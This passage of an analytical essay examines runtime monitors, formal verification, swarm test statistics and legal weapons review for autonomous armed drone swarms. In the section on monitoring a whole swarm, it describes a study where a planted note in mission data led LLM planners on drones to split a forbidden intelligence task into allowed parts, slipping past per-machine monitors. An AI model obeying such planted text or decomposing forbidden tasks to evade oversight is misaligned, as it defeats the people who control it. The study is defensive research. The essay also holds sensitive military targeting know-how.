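Tests on real aircraft are encouraging, but they had good measurements. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports 14 test scenarios over five flights in a modified F-16, in which the software kept the jet within its altitude, acceleration and geofence limits even when the pilot tried to break them. In *Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree* (2025), a quadcopter stayed behind its fence when commanded to a position beyond it, but its position came from a motion-capture system, which a jammed drone over a field would not have. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadcopter avoided every obstacle in a cluttered hallway, but *h* dipped slightly below zero several times because of modelling errors and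 changing observations. A real fence therefore needs a safety margin even when the mathematics is right.

Overriding learned software may do little to improve safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, July 2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones with corrupted satellite positions. Learned software adjusted each drone's speed to keep it at least 100 metres from the others. Adding a barrier function that overrode the software's commands made almost no difference to safety, even though it assumed the worst positions consistent with the data. Feeding those same positions to the learned software, without overriding its commands, cut near-collisions by 90 per cent.

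A badly chosen override can be nearly useless. The drones could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and Zongo and Wei found that the override's performance depended heavily on the formula for *h*. Their better method, correcting the inputs, works only because the learned software already responds well to danger. It gives no guarantee if that software is faulty, which is when a monitor is needed. An army could reasonably use both methods.

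### Why a monitor cannot approve a target

The fence monitor can work because it gets the drone's position from sources other than the software it checks. A monitor for target types would usually have only the recogniser's own output. ASTM requires a separate component to check that data from unverified software are in range and consistent with what is known before a monitor relies on them. For a recogniser, this component can check that the reported class is on the permitted list, that the score is above the threshold and perhaps that the object is about the right size. However, a lorry of the right size would pass all these checks if the recogniser mislabelled it "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.99.

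Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, but checking the label a network gives a vehicle is no easier than recognising the vehicle. The army could add a second network to check the labels, and it might catch some errors, but engineers couldn't fully verify that network either, and it might make the same mistakes as the first. A monitor can check that a commander's approval is authentic and has not expired, but it can't check whether the commander's decision was right.

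Another of Sha's examples fits weapons better. After major surgery, a patient can press a button on a pump to get more painkiller, which is lethal in large enough amounts. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the whole system still has to be safe. The pump can keep it safe by limiting the dose, without judging how much pain the patient is in.

A monitor on each of the 12 drones could limit the harm from a bad recogniser in the same way. It could block any attack that would land outside the rectangle, finish after the twentieth minute or use a permission that the drone doesn't have. In the June trial of Swarm Forge, a monitor that checked where each strike would land could have blocked the attack on the white Chevrolets because they were parked outside the area, but it would have allowed the attack if they had been parked inside.

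### Monitoring a whole swarm

A swarm can break a limit even when every drone's own monitor reports compliance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. A large language model on each machine planned its tasks, while ordinary software did the driving and flying. The orders prohibited the swarm from compiling a complete intelligence profile of a protected site without approval. A misleading note planted in the mission data led the models to divide the forbidden task into four parts, each allowed on its own.

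The system has monitors at three levels. One on each machine checks that machine's actions, a squad monitor combines the reports from its squad, and a mission monitor combines all the reports. The four machine-level monitors detected no violations, but the mission monitor detected three and identified the machines involved. The swarm had collected the profile and exceeded its total limit on radio transmissions, and one drone had entered a sensitive zone without authorisation.

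The more important result concerns missing reports. The team deleted one report in one test and jammed one machine in another. A conventional central monitor treated missing information as evidence that nothing had happened, and across the two tests it wrongly cleared the swarm of three violations, while the new system wrongly cleared it of none. The new system didn't detect any more violations than the conventional monitor, but it returned "unknown" where the evidence was incomplete. Over four kinds of mission, the conventional monitor gave nine false all-clears and the new one none.

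The team ran the mission only in simulation, first in a simple one and then with four simulated copters running ArduPilot's flight software. It tested the messaging system separately with real message-handling software, where the typical delay was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when a tenth of messages were lost and had to be resent. It has not yet combined all these parts into one working system. Kekatos and colleagues also warn that their clean scores come from controlled tests and don't measure accuracy in operation.

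The team has also not yet fully proved that the method is sound. It argues that the method is sound for violations that a finite set of events can establish and no later event can undo, as long as any loss of reports is noticeable. The main design also assumes that each machine reports its own actions truthfully, and the mission monitor can detect only combinations that someone has thought to prohibit.

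This system informs a commander but doesn't override the machines. It would be of little use to the 12 drones once they lose contact, because the mission monitor would output "unknown" for the whole flight. The drones can still keep to collective limits that the army divided among them before launch, such as the four permissions to attack. A ban on a particular combination of actions is much harder to divide this way.

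### Software, a separate processor or a circuit

Sha says engineers must verify more than the backup's logic. They must also check that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or backup, that both run on time, and that the backup works despite every fault the designers planned for. How well a drone meets these conditions depends largely on where the monitor runs.

| Where the monitor runs | Cost and weight | What it should survive | What can still defeat it |
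|---|---|---|---|
| A program beside the learned software | No new parts | Bad commands from the learned software | A crash, delay or restart of the shared computer |
| An isolated part of the same chip | Little or no extra weight, but a suitable chip and more engineering | A crash of the learned software's operating system | Failure of the chip or its power supply |
| A separate processor | Usually a few grams and a modest cost, or nothing extra if the flight controller has room | Failure of the AI computer | Faults in its own software, or in sensors that both processors use |
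| A dedicated circuit | Often light and cheap to copy, but expensive to design and change | Faults in software and operating systems | Wrong inputs, a wrong limit or physical damage |

SOTER's 34 simulated crashes show the weakness of the cheapest option, which is to run the backup on an ordinary computer where it has to compete for processing time. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) isolated the monitor from the neural network on a single chip, because separate computers can be too large, heavy or power-hungry for some machines. They used a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer between separate operating systems, to reserve memory and processing time for each side. This setup handled faults in the learned software on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover.

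That objection is weaker for many small drones, which already have a flight controller separate from the AI computer. Putting the monitor there adds no weight, and the monitor keeps running if the recogniser's computer crashes. But the flight controller also runs other complex software, so the designers would have to show that this software can't block or delay the monitor.

Building the monitor in hardware protects against the widest range of faults. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the protection into hardware so that it would survive faults in the operating system and the main processor as well as in the control program. The protection held when they deliberately introduced controller and operating-system faults into a balancing pendulum system. They also designed a pacemaker this way.

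*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, July 2026) proposes using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to control how the members of a swarm work together. The chip sits between the AI software and the machine. The software sends it short messages that give the sender, subject, time and level of confidence. The chip rejects expired messages and can block a sensitive action until a human approves it. A separate safety layer close to the motors limits their power and can force an emergency stop.

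Expiring messages would suit a 20-minute permission well, but the proposal is still a concept, with no prototype or measurements. The chip would also receive the recogniser's confidence as a number, with no way to check whether it is reliable. Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge that when the safety layer makes one drone abort, the others continue as before. If the first drone aborted because of a fault they all share, the rest should probably stop too.

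The simplest circuit for an armed drone is a hardware interlock, which physically keeps the weapon inactive unless certain conditions hold. Elapsed time is the easiest condition to build in, since a timer needs neither a camera nor a position. A polygon fence is harder because the circuit needs a position estimate, which probably comes from software. It would make sense to put the time limit and the permission to attack in a circuit, and leave the fence to a monitor on the flight controller. Changing a circuit's limit between missions should require a deliberate step by the crew, so that software can't change it on its own.

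### False overrides and monitors that disagree

A monitor can also step in when nothing is wrong. One that runs ten times a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute flight. If each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 70 per cent of flights will have at least one. To limit false alarms to one flight in 100, the chance per check would have to be about one in 1.2 million. False alarms are a safety problem because crews who keep losing missions to them will want to switch the monitor off.

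ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and choose a trigger that meets it. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but also delays real alarms. When Kekatos and colleagues set their system to flag a machine after two seconds of silence, it raised about 2.9 false alarms per mission. Waiting ten seconds eliminated them, but the system then took about nine seconds to detect real jamming.

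Control can also switch back and forth between the two controllers when a drone stays near the limit that triggers the override. SOTER avoids this by returning control only once the drone is far enough inside the safe region that no command could make it leave within two monitoring periods. An armed drone may return flight control to the learned software in this way, but its permission to attack should stay withdrawn.

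The timing of an override matters most during an attack. A quadcopter that needs 40 metres to stop can't stop short of a target 30 metres away, so the monitor has to turn it aside, and someone must have checked beforehand what lies in that direction. The monitor should make its strictest checks before the final approach begins, while a false alarm would still only mean missing the target.

Two monitors can require conflicting actions even when both are working correctly. Suppose a drone is 20 metres from its fence, where the simple speed rule allows at most 4 metres a second, and another drone is approaching fast from behind. A collision monitor might require at least 6 metres a second. No forward speed satisfies both, though the drone may be able to climb out of the way. ASTM requires an arbitrator, a component that chooses exactly one response when monitors conflict, and suggests choosing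 the one with the lowest risk. Desai and colleagues proved that separate monitors can work together if they control different outputs, but left open the case in which one monitor's switch requires another to switch.

Permission to attack is easier to settle than the flight path. If any monitor can withdraw permission and none can restore it, two monitors can never give conflicting orders about the weapon. The arbitrator then only has to choose where the disarmed drone should fly, and engineers can work through those cases before launch. The drawback is more false alarms, because each added monitor can also stop the attack by mistake.

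## Testing and proving the limits for a whole swarm

A fence monitor that works on one drone should work on each of 12 identical drones, provided that the other eleven can't affect it. That condition can easily fail, because a drone that swerves to avoid another may cross a fence it would never have crossed alone. Other limits, such as the cap of four engagements or a minimum distance between drones, apply to the group, so a proof about a single drone can't establish them. Risk also adds up across drones, so a level that is acceptable for one may not be acceptable for the swarm.

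The most direct way to prove a limit for the whole swarm is to check every state the swarm could be in. Suppose each drone has 20 modes, such as searching, waiting for the link and returning. Twelve drones then have 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, joint states, and a computer checking a million a second would need 130 years. If the software also records which of the rectangle's 600 100-metre squares each drone is in, the swarm has about 9 × 10⁴⁸ joint states.

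Engineers get round this by checking whole sets of states at once, by splitting the problem into parts or by testing a sample.

### Proving what a neural network can output

Reachability analysis calculates everything a system could do from a given range of starting conditions. For a neural network, that range might be one picture and every version of it in which each pixel is slightly brighter or darker. An analysis tool works through the network layer by layer and calculates a region that contains every possible output. If the region includes no forbidden output, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool can divide the inputs into smaller ranges and try again, until it finishes the proof, finds a real violation or runs out of time.

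Researchers compare these tools in a yearly contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists problems on networks of up to 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor measure of how much a tool has to prove. Some problems for the largest network, an image classifier, let only one pixel vary. The contest's two vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

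The competition problem closest to a drone's recogniser uses YOLO, a common object detector. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the problem's designers replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier. The verification tool has to prove that, after any small change to a picture, the detector still produces at least one box that names the same object with a high enough score.

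That would rule out one kind of miss. An army should worry more about false alarms, so it would want a proof that the recogniser never labels a lorry "armoured vehicle". A tool could attempt this for small pixel changes to one picture of one lorry, but not for all lorries, because nobody has a mathematical definition of which pictures show a lorry. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors that resist deliberate tampering with their pictures, also describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors.

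The tools can also be wrong. The 2025 contest gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and it included problems designed to test the tools themselves. An army that relies on such a proof should have a second, independently written tool check it.

### The compressed networks of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is the best-known example of how proving something about a network differs from proving that an aircraft is safe. Its designers first calculated its advice as a very large table, and researchers then proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together were about a thousandth of the size. These networks became a standard benchmark for verification researchers, who mostly proved statements about a single output, such as that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.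 But avoiding a collision can take many turns, and each turn changes the network's next input.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole sequence of events leading to a near-collision, in which two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They worked backwards from near-collisions one second at a time to see whether any could have begun with the aircraft far apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings, which left about 1.27 million near-collisions to trace. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that only flew straight, all of which favoured the system.

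The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the same failures occurred when Bak and Tran ran the original networks without rounding. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found another collision just below that range. A small drone flying at 20 metres (66 feet) a second would be slower than the minimum speed the networks were meant for.

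Random simulation was a poor way to find these failures. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 failures on average. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. Even across 150 million simulations, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in the converging failures, whereas the backward search found one in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

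The result applies to an early prototype, so it isn't evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. The analysis also covered only two aircraft, whereas a swarm of twelve drones has 66 pairs, and one drone may have to avoid several others at once.

### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. As Peper and colleagues explain, engineers can join two components if the guarantees of the first satisfy the assumptions of the second. For the fence, the navigation software might guarantee that its position estimate is within 100 metres of the drone's true position. The monitor assumes this and guarantees that the drone stays inside the fence. Engineers can then check the two separately, without listing their joint states.

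Dividing the permissions to attack among the drones before launch is a contract of this kind, and few other limits on a swarm could be proved as briefly as the cap it sets. If each drone keeps to its own share, the total number of attacks cannot exceed the cap, because the shares add up to no more than that, whether the swarm has 12 drones or 12,000.

Contracts are much harder to write for a camera and its recogniser, because their accuracy depends on the surroundings. A guarantee that was true on a test range in Florida may be false in a Ukrainian village, which would invalidate the rest of the proof.

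### Checking the drones in pairs

Swarm software that learns to coordinate is harder still to verify, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) addressed this problem in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, using simulated drones that search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and exchange short messages. They trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the drones' neural networks. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. A model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a model, then calculated the chance that each pair of drones would collide during a mission.

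Any collision in the swarm has to involve at least one pair, so the pairs' chances add up to a ceiling for the whole group:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

For seven drones, the risks for the 21 pairs added up to 0.41 per cent, close to the 0.38 per cent in simulation and below the limit of 1 per cent. The check took three hours and 46 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for three drones. This sum is an upper bound on the swarm's risk, and it rises quickly with the number of pairs. At 0.03 per cent per pair, Farooq and Iqbal calculate 1.35 per cent for ten drones and 1.98 per cent for twelve, both over the limit. The true risk might still be acceptable, but this method couldn't show it.

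The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The trees disagree with the networks on 2.1 per cent of actions, and over a 200-step mission the worst-case bound on the chance of a collision exceeds 400 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Farooq and Iqbal therefore rely on 10,000 simulated missions, in which the networks did slightly better than the trees. They also estimate that errors in the pairs' figures could add as much as 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. They say the total would stay well below 1 per cent, but by my arithmetic it could reach about 2.1 per cent.

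The drones in the study started at random points across the grid, so the results don't cover drones that start close together. A crew launching 12 drones from one field would start them close together on every mission.

### Proofs for any number of drones

Some proofs don't depend on how many drones there are. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) modelled robots that each move along a track and must stop inside a target zone, using a sensor that may be off by one position. The model had 201 joint states with two robots and about 10²⁷ with 30. The model checker checked 30 robots in 18 seconds because it handles large sets of states together, but it couldn't finish 90 within an hour.

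They then proved that, for systems of this kind, a rule about any two robots only needs to be checked with two robots. That check took less than a tenth of a second, and its result holds for any number of robots. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) addresses similar questions, such as whether two members of a group of unknown size can ever be in a restricted area together.

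No method can do this for every system, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio's requires identical robots that interact in limited ways. The 12 drones aren't identical, since only four have permission to attack, so a model of them would need at least two types of drone. Realistic detail also makes checking harder. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments that modelled each robot closely on its real software, and checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

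*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended the approach to groups whose members use a neural network to perceive their situation. Its example is a game in which each member of a colony either guards it and loses health, or rests. If nobody guards, everyone loses health. The network has only two hidden layers of four neurons each. Over three to five rounds, a colony of two had no way to keep both members alive, but any colony of three or more had a way to keep two alive.

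One of their theorems helps decide what size of swarm to test. In their type of model, a larger group can do everything a smaller one can, and sometimes more. A rule that something must never happen, once proved for 12 drones, therefore still holds after four have crashed, but a proof for three drones doesn't extend to 12. An army that tests its swarm software with three drones because they are cheaper could miss violations that occur only in larger swarms.

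### Group behaviour that nobody planned

The colony game is a small example of emergent behaviour, which appears in a group although no member has it alone. In another case, Farooq and Iqbal wanted their drones to take on different roles in at least 75 per cent of missions, but the drones did so in 68.8 per cent because they responded to whatever was nearby instead of dividing up the work. The decision trees were also least faithful to the networks when drones were close together. About 68 per cent of the disagreements occurred when a drone had three or more neighbours within radio range, so the proof was weakest where the drones influenced one another most.

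A damaged drone may cause more trouble than a destroyed one. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes experiments by Winfield and Nembrini in which a robot that partly failed caused the swarm more problems than one that failed completely. This makes sense if the others still respond to the damaged robot, since a drone that has lost its position but keeps transmitting can mislead its neighbours. Tests should therefore include drones with one broken part as well as the complete loss of a drone.

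Engineers can check for group behaviour they have thought of, but behaviour nobody has listed is harder to check for. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes a model with about 55 properties, including separate checks for one robot and for several robots in a zone near a fire exit. Butler and colleagues warn that coordination software may work in simulation but make real vehicles oscillate or get stuck waiting for one another.

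Drones can produce a group effect without communicating. If their links are jammed, the four armed drones can't coordinate their targets, so all four may attack the same vehicle. This would comply with every limit in the mission file, but people sheltering beside the vehicle would face four explosions instead of one, and rescuers might arrive between the first and the last. When the commander assesses the worst four attacks, the cases should include four on the same spot.

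### Eight drones outdoors

Most of this work is done only in simulation. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying swarms. Only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments, and 1 per cent involved more than three drones. They flew their own system on eight quadcopters, each with a Raspberry Pi computer, satellite positioning and a low-power radio.

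Every half-second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions and speeds it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its satellite position. It starts with one large time step, which gives an oversized box, then repeats the calculation with smaller steps to tighten the box until its computing time runs out. It then broadcasts the box to other drones, which compare it with their own. If a drone finds an overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. If two drones' boxes don't overlap, the pair is safe until the boxes expire, as long as the motion model and the error limits are right.

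In the test, the drones tracked ground targets over an area of 7,800 square metres. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point at the same height, as faulty swarm software might. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, and the drones avoided every one. The test drones had a top speed of 10 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, the speed of the 12 drones, a 3.2-second warning would come 64 metres before the meeting point. Braking takes 40 metres, so the drones would have to start braking within 1.2 seconds of the warning.

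The trials also exposed faults that the simulation had missed. The box calculation was supposed to take at most 5 milliseconds but took up to 16, because the software started another round of tightening whenever any time remained. Phillips and colleagues changed the software to predict whether the next round would fit, which cut the longest time to 5.3 milliseconds.

The radio was a more serious problem. Every message arrived without delay in simulation, but outdoors about 40 per cent never arrived, and the average delay was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. In the second set of flights, the longest delays ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 seconds. Two drones also had much more variable delays than the other six, despite having the same hardware and software, which complicates any proof that assumes identical drones. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computers could handle a swarm of 3,968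 drones, but expect the radio network to fail long before the swarm reaches that size.

A drone that receives no message detects no danger and flies on. The paper's remedy is to send enough messages before a collision that at least one is likely to arrive. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a building or a jammer could block all five.

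The paper's formula for how often to send messages also seems to contain a sign error. If *T* is how far ahead the boxes look and *τ* is the radio delay, the fifth message goes out after four intervals and has to arrive before *T* runs out. The longest acceptable interval is therefore

$$T_v = \frac{T - \tau}{4}$$

The published formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, so it wrongly allows more time between messages when the radio is slower. With a half-second delay, the correct maximum interval is 0.875 seconds, so the half-second interval used in the trials is short enough. With the longest measured delay, the maximum falls to about 0.3 seconds, and the trials' interval is too long. Neither maximum includes time to brake.

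The flights are still the best evidence here that drones can run this kind of check outdoors on cheap computers. But the method would not help the 12 drones once jamming cut their links to one another. They would have to divide the airspace before launch, for example by giving each drone its own altitude band, much as they divide the permissions to attack. If jamming began just after the drones braked, the all-clear would never arrive, and the whole swarm would hover until another failsafe took over.

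### Finding rare failures in simulation

Simulation is the only affordable way to run millions of trials, but the results apply only to the simulated world, and only to the situations someone chose to sample. Simulation can show that a failure is possible, but it can't rule out all failures.

Rare-event sampling can find failures in fewer simulated flights. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions much more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each result to compensate. Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 1,000, and the swarm loses a drone over the fence on one gusty flight in 100, so the overall rate is one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 300,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, while simulating only gusty flights would need about 300.

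This depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. Someone sampling random ACAS Xu encounters might reasonably have concentrated on very slow aircraft, because the failures they had seen involved slow aircraft, and so missed the collision at 964 feet per second. Working backwards from the accident avoids that guess but requires a model simple enough to run in reverse. Enemy action is harder to account for than weather. Engineers can measure how often gusts occur, but an enemy who discovers which kind of jamming confuses the swarm will use it every time.

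### How many clean trials are enough

If a drone breaks a limit with probability *p* per trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below some value, the army needs enough clean trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less at that value:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a drone's failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 flight hours if each flight lasts 20 minutes. A drone that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would still pass this test about one time in 20. If one failure occurs, the army needs about 4,700 trials in total. It should set this rule before testing starts, because testers will otherwise be tempted to explain the failure away and keep counting.

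By the same formula, Phillips and colleagues' 140 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.1 per cent. That upper limit is too low, because one command sent the whole swarm to the same point, which means many of the 140 attempts probably happened together and were not independent.

The chance that at least one drone fails grows with the size of the group. If each drone has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a group of *k* drones is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is 1.2 per cent for 12 drones and 9.5 per cent for 100. To keep the chance to 1 per cent for a group of 100, each drone has to fail less than about once in 10,000 trials, and showing this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

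### When every drone has the same fault

These figures assume that the drones fail independently, which is doubtful when all 12 run the same model. Copies of a network give the same answer when they receive the same picture, and the drones also share their map, their other software and the weather. In Melbourne, wind brought down 427 of 500 drones in one evening.

Reliability engineers describe this with a common-cause fraction, β, the share of each drone's failures that come from a cause affecting all the drones at once. If each drone fails on a mission with probability *p*, a shared failure occurs with probability β*p*, and each drone also fails on its own with probability about (1 − β)*p*. The table uses 12 drones that each fail on average once in 1,000 missions.

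| Common-cause fraction | At least one drone fails | At least four fail | All 12 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19% | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 10³⁶ |
| 1% | 1.18% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.08% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.65% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A common-cause fraction of only 10 per cent makes four or more drones about 200,000 times more likely to fail together. The average number of failures is the same in every row, and the share of missions with any failure falls as the fraction rises. A test report that gives only those two figures could make the most dangerous swarm look like the best one.

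When a fault affects the whole swarm, each mission counts as only one trial, however many drones fly in it. An army that flies 250 missions with 12 drones each collects 3,000 drone flights, but only 250 trials for such a fault. If the fault occurs in one mission in 10,000, there is a 97.5 per cent chance that none of the 250 missions will reveal it. Showing that it is rarer than that would take about 30,000 missions without the fault, flown in varied conditions, because flying them all over the same range in the same dry summer would give much weaker evidence.

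I don't think any army will fly 30,000 swarm missions before fielding a small drone. An army can instead look for shared faults directly, by testing the recogniser on many different recordings of decoys, civilian vehicles and bad weather, and by making the same part fail on every drone at once. The cap on engagements still limits how many wrong attacks a shared fault can cause.

### Whether mixed models help

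The army could put one recogniser on half the drones and a different one on the rest. Suppose each model has a fault that makes every drone using it fail on one mission in 10,000. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance that all 12 drones fail together falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. But the chance that at least six fail roughly doubles, because a fault in either model is enough to cause it.

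The two models' faults are unlikely to be unrelated. If the networks learned from similar pictures, the same type of lorry may be missing from both training sets, and a good decoy may fool both. Suppose half the faults that affect every drone running one model also affect the drones running the other. All 12 drones then fail in about one mission in 20,000, and six or more fail in about one in 6,700. Compared with using a single model, mixing halves the chance that all 12 fail but increases the chance that six or more fail by half. Wind, jamming and an out-of-date map would still affect every drone.

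For attacks, a better design would put both models on each armed drone and require them to agree. A wrong attack would then happen only if a fault affected both models, which in this example happens in one mission in 20,000. If only one model had a fault, the army would just lose the chance to attack a target. However, the second model needs power and processing time that a small drone may not have.

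## Legal review, approval and later software changes

Once an army has test results for its 12 drones, lawyers have to decide whether it may field them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The lawyers' decision covers the drones as tested, so if someone later changes the software, the army has to work out how much of that decision still applies.

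### Who has to review weapons, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and most of Europe. A party has to review the weapons it buys as well as those it builds, so it can't simply rely on the seller's assurances or the exporting country's review. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law obliges other non-parties to review new weapons.

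Researchers know of standing review procedures in only a small minority of states, probably a couple of dozen at most. Others may review weapons without announcing it, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish anything. It also lets each state choose its reviewers. Britain uses military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, the United States uses the lawyers of each armed service, and Sweden uses a delegation that includes military and medical experts.

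The December draft from the GGE on LAWS listed legal reviews among the measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on UN disarmament meetings, recorded complaints that this wording turned reviews, testing and training into recommendations. The wording changes little for parties to Additional Protocol I, because Article 36 already requires them to conduct reviews, but the recommendation may be the only provision on reviews that applies to other states.

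A review covers a weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to foresee every misuse. Reviewers can attach conditions to an approval. Mexico's delegate told the GGE that reviews are needed to identify in advance the conditions for using these weapons lawfully, according to a UN transcript. For drones that nobody can call back, those conditions should become limits that no mission file may exceed.

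### What the reviewer needs from the engineers

The engineers should first describe the intended use, including the targets, terrain, weather and whether the drones will fly without a link. They should then list every limit and where it is enforced, because a time limit enforced by a circuit deserves more trust than a neural network's restriction to military vehicles. They should also identify the exact software version tested and report results separately for each site and condition.

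The list of known failures is probably the most useful document and the one a manufacturer has least reason to write. If it lists no failures, that may only mean that nobody looked for them. A reviewer should therefore ask for the raw results, including those from trials that the testers stopped or excluded, and have someone outside the company repeat a sample of the trials.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published exercises that can help reviewers practise. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina suggest that users either take an existing weapon and ask how it could operate lawfully in a scenario, or start with the intended use and work out what the weapon would have to do. One of their general questions is whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous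 one intended for the same effect.

The compendium has 43 fictional scenarios and, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), "does not provide answers". The conclusions below are those of a hypothetical reviewer.

### Reviewing the drones against one scenario

In scenario AIR-304, the country Alpha is at war with its neighbour Beta. Before dawn, Alpha detects a small Beta convoy carrying munitions and heavy equipment towards a mountain pass. People on foot and light commercial vehicles also use the road, which serves scattered homes. The convoy will soon enter steep terrain where Alpha can barely observe it from above. Alpha may attack the military trucks and their escorts.

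Persi Paoli and colleagues do not name a weapon, and they ask users to label anything they add. Suppose Alpha wants to use the 12 drones, with four armed as before and a 20-minute permission. The drones' area is now a corridor 3 kilometres long and 400 metres wide along the road, and engineers have retrained the recogniser to find military cargo trucks instead of armoured vehicles.

| Question | What the scenario leaves open | Evidence that would settle it |
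|---|---|---|
| Can the drones tell military trucks from civilian ones? | The truck models and the amount of civilian traffic | False-alarm rates for the valley's own commercial vehicles, in the dark and under trees |
| Does the weather allow it? | Conditions range from clear to thickening fog and may change during the attack | Tests with the drones' own cameras in fog and strong wind |
| Will the drones stay in the corridor? | Whether satellite positioning works in the valley | Flights in a similar valley with satellite signals jammed |
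| Who might the attack harm? | The distance to the nearest homes and the amount of munitions on the trucks | Recent surveillance, an estimate of the cargo and measured rates of missed people |
| What happens if the link fails? | Interference ranges from slight to a complete loss of communications | Trials that cut the link at each stage of an attack |
| Could another weapon do the job? | Which other weapons Alpha has within reach | A comparison of their arrival times and expected civilian harm |

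Suppose six military trucks and 30 civilian vehicles use the road, and the recogniser finds 95 per cent of the military trucks. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles, about 95 per cent of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent of them in fog, it produces an average of six false alarms and 5.7 correct ones, so more than half its alarms are wrong. The reviewer should refuse permission to use the drones in fog until tests show a much lower false-alarm rate.

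The 20-minute permission also looks too long for such a narrow corridor. If drift is 2 per cent of the distance flown, the safety margins on the two sides fill the corridor after 7 kilometres, or just under six minutes at full speed. The 7 kilometres includes any distance flown between the last reliable position fix and the corridor. Alpha would need either a much shorter flight or a map-matching system that it has tested over steep forest.

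The cargo could do far more damage than the drones' own charges. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the mass of explosive, so the blast from five tonnes on a truck would reach about 17 times as far as that from a one-kilogram charge. A reviewer would learn little about the danger to a roadside house from a test of the drone's munition against an empty truck. Approval could require a minimum distance from homes, calculated from the largest load the convoy might be carrying.

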